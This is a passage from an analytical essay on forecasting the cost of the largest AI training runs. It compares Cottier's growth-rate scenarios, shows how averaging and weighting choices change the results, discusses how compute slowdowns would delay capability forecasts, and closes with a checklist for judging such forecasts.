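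Whether the trend could possibly continue also depends on assumptions about the economy. Josh You wrote for Epoch AI that such growth in computing would require "dramatic economic changes", which most readers will take as a reason to expect a slowdown. But transformative AI, as Cotra defines it, would cause such changes, so someone who expects it soon has less reason to rule out the trend.

### Judging a best guess

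Readers can't check a best guess by repeating a calculation, so they have to judge it by the forecaster's reasons, interval and record. Cottier's reasons are unusually easy to examine because he published each adjustment, including those based on intuition. His interval is harder to accept because it leaves almost no chance that the historical rate continues, even though he thought a $200 billion training run by 2035 was more than 10% likely.

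It is hard to judge Cottier's forecasting from one date that may lie 14 years away. Smaller claims with a probability attached are easier to score. In his report for Epoch AI, he was 70% confident that the most expensive run of 2021 had cost less than $45 million. Lohn and Musser's projection implied $450 million. Epoch AI later estimated that the record cost at the time was about $4 million, so Cottier was right as far as outsiders can tell. One success at 70% confidence proves little, but a few dozen such claims would show whether his probabilities deserve trust.

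Cottier's best guess of 0.2 OOM a year is a long-run average, and he did not intend it to be used to estimate the cost in a specific year such as 2027.

### The revision of February 2023

Nine days after publishing the report, Cottier removed the extrapolated lines from his charts of past costs and rewrote his summary to give dates under different assumptions instead of a growth rate.

Both changes address ways a reader could be misled. A chart line that runs through 124 known systems and on to 2030 looks equally solid throughout, although only part of it rests on data. The revised report still charts the two forecasts, but separately, next to the assumptions behind each. Growth rates can also mislead, because few readers can tell that 0.2 and 0.49 OOM a year lead to dates eight years apart.

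The revised summary still gives both results in the same format, a year followed by a 90% interval. A reader who compares the widths of the intervals will conclude that the naive date is more certain, although its interval doesn't account for a possible break in the trend. It would be clearer to write "2032 if costs keep growing at the 2009–2022 rate" and then say how likely that condition is, which the summary doesn't do.

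Epoch AI worded a forecast of company revenue more carefully in early 2026. It calculated that Anthropic could overtake OpenAI by the middle of the year "if recent trends continue", warned that growth this fast often slows, and said the crossover would probably come that year or the next. Readers could tell which date came from the trend and which was Epoch's own judgement. Anthropic's growth then sped up, which shows that a trend can break by accelerating as well as by slowing.

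### Combining the two

A planner who averages the forecasts to get one figure will get very different results depending on the type of average. If both forecasts start from Grok 4's $490 million in mid-2025, they differ only in growth and the dispute over starting costs is set aside. The largest run at the start of 2030 then costs $79 billion if costs grow by 0.49 orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, or $3.9 billion if they grow by 0.2 OOM a year. With equal weights, the arithmetic mean is $41 billion and the geometric mean, which averages the logarithms, is $17 billion (own arithmetic).

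Neither scenario predicts either of these figures. Applying Cottier's growth intervals to the same starting cost gives $23 billion to $162 billion if the trend continues and $1.4 billion to $11 billion if growth slows (own arithmetic). The geometric mean, $17 billion, falls between the two ranges. A company that built power plants for a $17 billion training run would have too little capacity if the trend continued and too much if growth slowed.

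The arithmetic mean, $41 billion, is useful to an insurer or a government that budgets for many similar risks and so cares about the average outcome. But it is roughly half the fast scenario's cost, and would hardly change if the slow scenario's cost were halved or doubled.

Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, estimated how many AI models would exceed the computing thresholds in European and American rules by 2028. The answer depends on how fast the total computing used for AI grows. Past data showed it growing by a factor of 6.3 a year, while a detailed forecast of chip production and use implied a factor of 3.4. They gave the forecast three times as much weight as the past data and arrived at a factor of 4.1 a year.

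To represent uncertainty, they added random variation with a standard deviation of 0.5, so 90% of their simulated rates lie between about 3.3 and 4.9 times a year (own arithmetic). The historical rate is more than four standard deviations from the middle of that range, so their simulations almost never include a future in which the historical trend continues, even though they considered that trend credible enough to give it a quarter of the weight.

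The forecast also depends on whether the two growth rates or their outcomes are averaged. The average rate of 4.1 times a year multiplies computing by about 280 over four years. Averaging the two four-year outcomes with the same weights gives a factor of about 490 (own arithmetic).

They called their weights subjective and repeated the calculation with different ones. Raising the weight on past growth from 10% to 50% increased the median number of models above 10^26 floating-point operations in 2028 from 64 to 101. This count is fairly robust to the choice of weights, but a forecast of the largest run's cost is not. The same change raises the arithmetic mean of that cost for 2030 from $11 billion to $41 billion (own arithmetic).

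It is better to report both scenarios with their weights, or to turn them into the probability of passing a stated cost. The probabilities below treat each growth rate as a bell curve about as wide as Cottier's interval and start from $490 million (own arithmetic, rounded to the nearest 5%):

| Weight on the trend continuing | Chance that the largest run costs over $10 billion at the start of 2030 | Chance that it costs over $50 billion |
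|---|---|---|
| 25% | 30% | 20% |
| 50% | 55% | 40% |
| 75% | 75% | 60% |

Someone planning electricity supply can pick the cost that matters for their decision and see how much the result depends on the weight given to each forecast. Choosing the weight is still a judgement, but the table shows that choice, which an average would hide.

### A trend that lasts until an uncertain date

Each scenario assumes a constant growth rate from 2025 onwards. It may be more realistic to assume that fast growth continues for a while and then slows at some unknown point. Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla made this assumption in their projection for Epoch AI. Training compute had been doubling about every six months, and they assumed that its growth would eventually slow to roughly its older pace of doubling every 20 months. That pace is close to Moore's law, the long-run trend towards cheaper and denser chips.

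The forecasters estimated how long fast growth could last from how quickly computing gets cheaper. If a tenfold fall in price takes 12 years, they thought fast growth could continue for about eight more years. If it takes seven years and specialised chips help, they expected about 12 years, and with a tenfold fall every four years, about 18. They gave these cases weights of 75%, 20% and 5%. A program then calculated 10,000 growth paths, each time drawing an end date at random from the weighted cases and growth rates from past data.

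In the median results, compute grows by 0.55 OOM a year in the late 2020s, 0.38 in the 2030s and 0.28 in the 2040s. Subtracting 0.12 for falling prices leaves cost growth of about 0.43, 0.26 and 0.16 OOM a year (own arithmetic). The first rate is close to that of the naive extrapolation, and the other two are within the range of the best guess. Growth in the model fades over several years around the end date, so it resembles a damped trend more than a sudden stop.

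For 2030, the median is 10^28.67 floating-point operations, and the range extends 0.8 orders of magnitude above that but almost 2 below it. The range is lopsided because an early slowdown can lower the result a great deal, but the result can't exceed the fast trend however late the slowdown comes.

The range still missed an early result. Its upper end for 2025 was 1.4 × 10^26 operations, but Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 used about 5 × 10^26. Even after the upper end is raised to allow for growth during the first half of the year, Grok 4 used 1.7 times as much computing (own arithmetic). Drawing end dates at random covers one kind of uncertainty, but not the chance that the record jumps well above its trend.

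For training costs, a simpler version needs only Cottier's two rates and a date at which one replaces the other. Starting again from $490 million in mid-2025 (own arithmetic):

| Growth falls from 0.49 to 0.2 OOM a year | Cost at the start of 2030 | Year in which cost passes $233 billion |
|---|---|---|
| In mid-2025 | $3.9 billion | 2039 |
| At the start of 2027 | $11 billion | 2037 |
| At the start of 2028 | $21 billion | 2035 |
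| At the start of 2029 | $40 billion | 2034 |
| Not before the threshold | $79 billion | 2031 |

Each extra year of fast growth brings the threshold date forward by almost a year and a half. If growth starts fast and slows later, costs between the two forecasts are ordinary outcomes. The geometric mean of the forecasts, about $17 billion, corresponds to a slowdown in late 2027, and the arithmetic mean, about $41 billion, corresponds to one around the start of 2029. Neither constant rate predicts these costs, so an average describes a possible future only if outcomes between the two scenarios can happen.

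A forecaster who considers the five rows equally likely would give a 40% chance of passing $233 billion before 2035, and an 80% chance that the largest run costs over $10 billion at the start of 2030. The forecaster can then change the weights using evidence about money and chips. For example, Hutcheson concluded for Epoch AI in August 2026 that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. That is a reason to put less weight on the earliest slowdowns, but it doesn't help in choosing between 2029 and 2032.

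### What capability forecasts inherit

Forecasts of AI capabilities often include an unstated forecast of spending. METR measures AI progress by the time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that an AI system completes with 50% success. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Developers' computing power also grew exponentially over those years, so anyone who simply extends the time-horizon trend is probably also assuming that computing power will keep growing at the same pace.

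Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, made that assumption explicit. In their model, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms, and algorithms improve through experiments, which also take compute. If both the time horizon and total research computing have grown at steady rates, the model gives:

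growth in time horizon = *c* × growth in research computing

where *c* is a constant. Halving the growth of computing halves the growth of the time horizon, because training runs and algorithmic progress both slow down.

In OpenAI's own projection of its spending, computing grows at about the old rate until 2028 and more slowly after that. Under this projection, the forecast date for AI systems to reach a time horizon of one month moves from 2029 to 2033. The delay is seven years if the systems have to succeed 80% of the time rather than half the time. Later milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them takes place after the slowdown.

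The forecasting model was checked by comparing small and large AI models within two families, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Models in a family share nearly the same algorithms, so differences in their performance mainly reflect compute. On logarithmic scales, the relationship between compute and performance was close to a straight line with a similar slope in both families, as the forecasting model requires. The largest models fell somewhat below the line. If that flattening is real, the delay a slowdown causes for one-week tasks grows from two years to seven.

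The main weakness is the assumption that compute alone limits progress in algorithms. If AI systems become good enough researchers to speed up that progress without more compute, spending would no longer predict capability. Including human researchers in the model makes little difference. When their numbers keep growing, halving compute growth lowers time-horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

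Cottier's two rates of cost growth, 0.49 and 0.2 OOM a year, correspond to computing growth of 0.66 and 0.37 OOM a year after adding Epoch AI's figure of 0.17 for better chips. By the same relationship, each doubling of the time horizon would take 1.8 times as long on the slower path (own arithmetic). If a tenfold increase in the time horizon takes two years at the fast rate, it would take about three and a half at the slow one.

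This holds only if final runs use a steady share of research computing. A forecaster who looked only at GPT-5's smaller final run would have expected capabilities to stall.

### What to look for at the end of 2027

The cost of the largest training run at the end of 2027 would be strong evidence of which growth rate is right. Starting from Grok 4, it would be about $8 billion at 0.49 OOM a year and $1.5 billion at 0.2 OOM a year. Cottier's intervals for growth give ranges of $4.1 billion to $12 billion and $0.9 billion to $2.8 billion, which don't overlap. The dividing line is about $3.6 billion (own arithmetic). If no run has cost much more than $490 million by then, growth will have been slower than in either forecast.

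The comparison has to be with Grok 4, not with the costs in Cottier's original forecasts, because those forecasts cross at about that time. A $1.5 billion run would match both, so we couldn't tell from it which was better, and an $8 billion run would be far above both.

Company accounts are unlikely to show which forecast is right. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that at least 66% of Anthropic's computing bill in the first half of 2026 went on training, research and internal use. If 66% of the $70.7 billion that Anthropic is committed to paying in the year to September 2027 also goes on these uses, and final training runs take a tenth of that portion, those runs will cost about $4.7 billion in total (own arithmetic). A single run could account for nearly all of that total, or a third of it. Anthropic also doesn't disclose how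 it divides its computing between these uses, according to Tom's Hardware.

A useful test therefore needs an estimate for a named model, made the same way as Grok 4's so that shared errors cancel out. The remaining error would have to exceed a factor of about 2.3 to put the result on the wrong side of the dividing line. Because the record rises in jumps, a large run finished a few months late could also make the result misleading. The comparison would therefore be worth repeating at the end of 2028, when projections at the two rates differ by a factor of ten (own arithmetic).

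Even a clear result would not settle how costs grow in later years. Anthropic links its recent results to capacity that it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, so a run in late 2027 will largely reflect what developers could finance in 2026. If growth fell to 0.12 OOM a year after an $8 billion run, costs might not reach $233 billion until 2040 (own arithmetic). That rate is within Cottier's range and close to what Cotra expected in the long run.

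### A checklist for any training-cost forecast

- Check what the cost includes. The final run, all research computing and the purchase price of the hardware can differ by a factor of ten or more.
- Find the starting run, its date and the year whose dollars the forecast uses. An early match with reality may come from a good starting cost and reveal nothing about growth.
- See which systems the growth rate comes from, and whether it describes the average system or the most expensive one.
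- Look for the "if". When the forecast has one, ask how likely the condition is. When it doesn't, ask why the forecaster expects growth to continue or slow.
- Ask what the interval covers. A range based on past data usually leaves out the chance that the trend breaks.
- If the forecast combines several scenarios, look for the weights and recalculate with different ones.
- Write down a cost and a date within the next two or three years that would count against the forecast.
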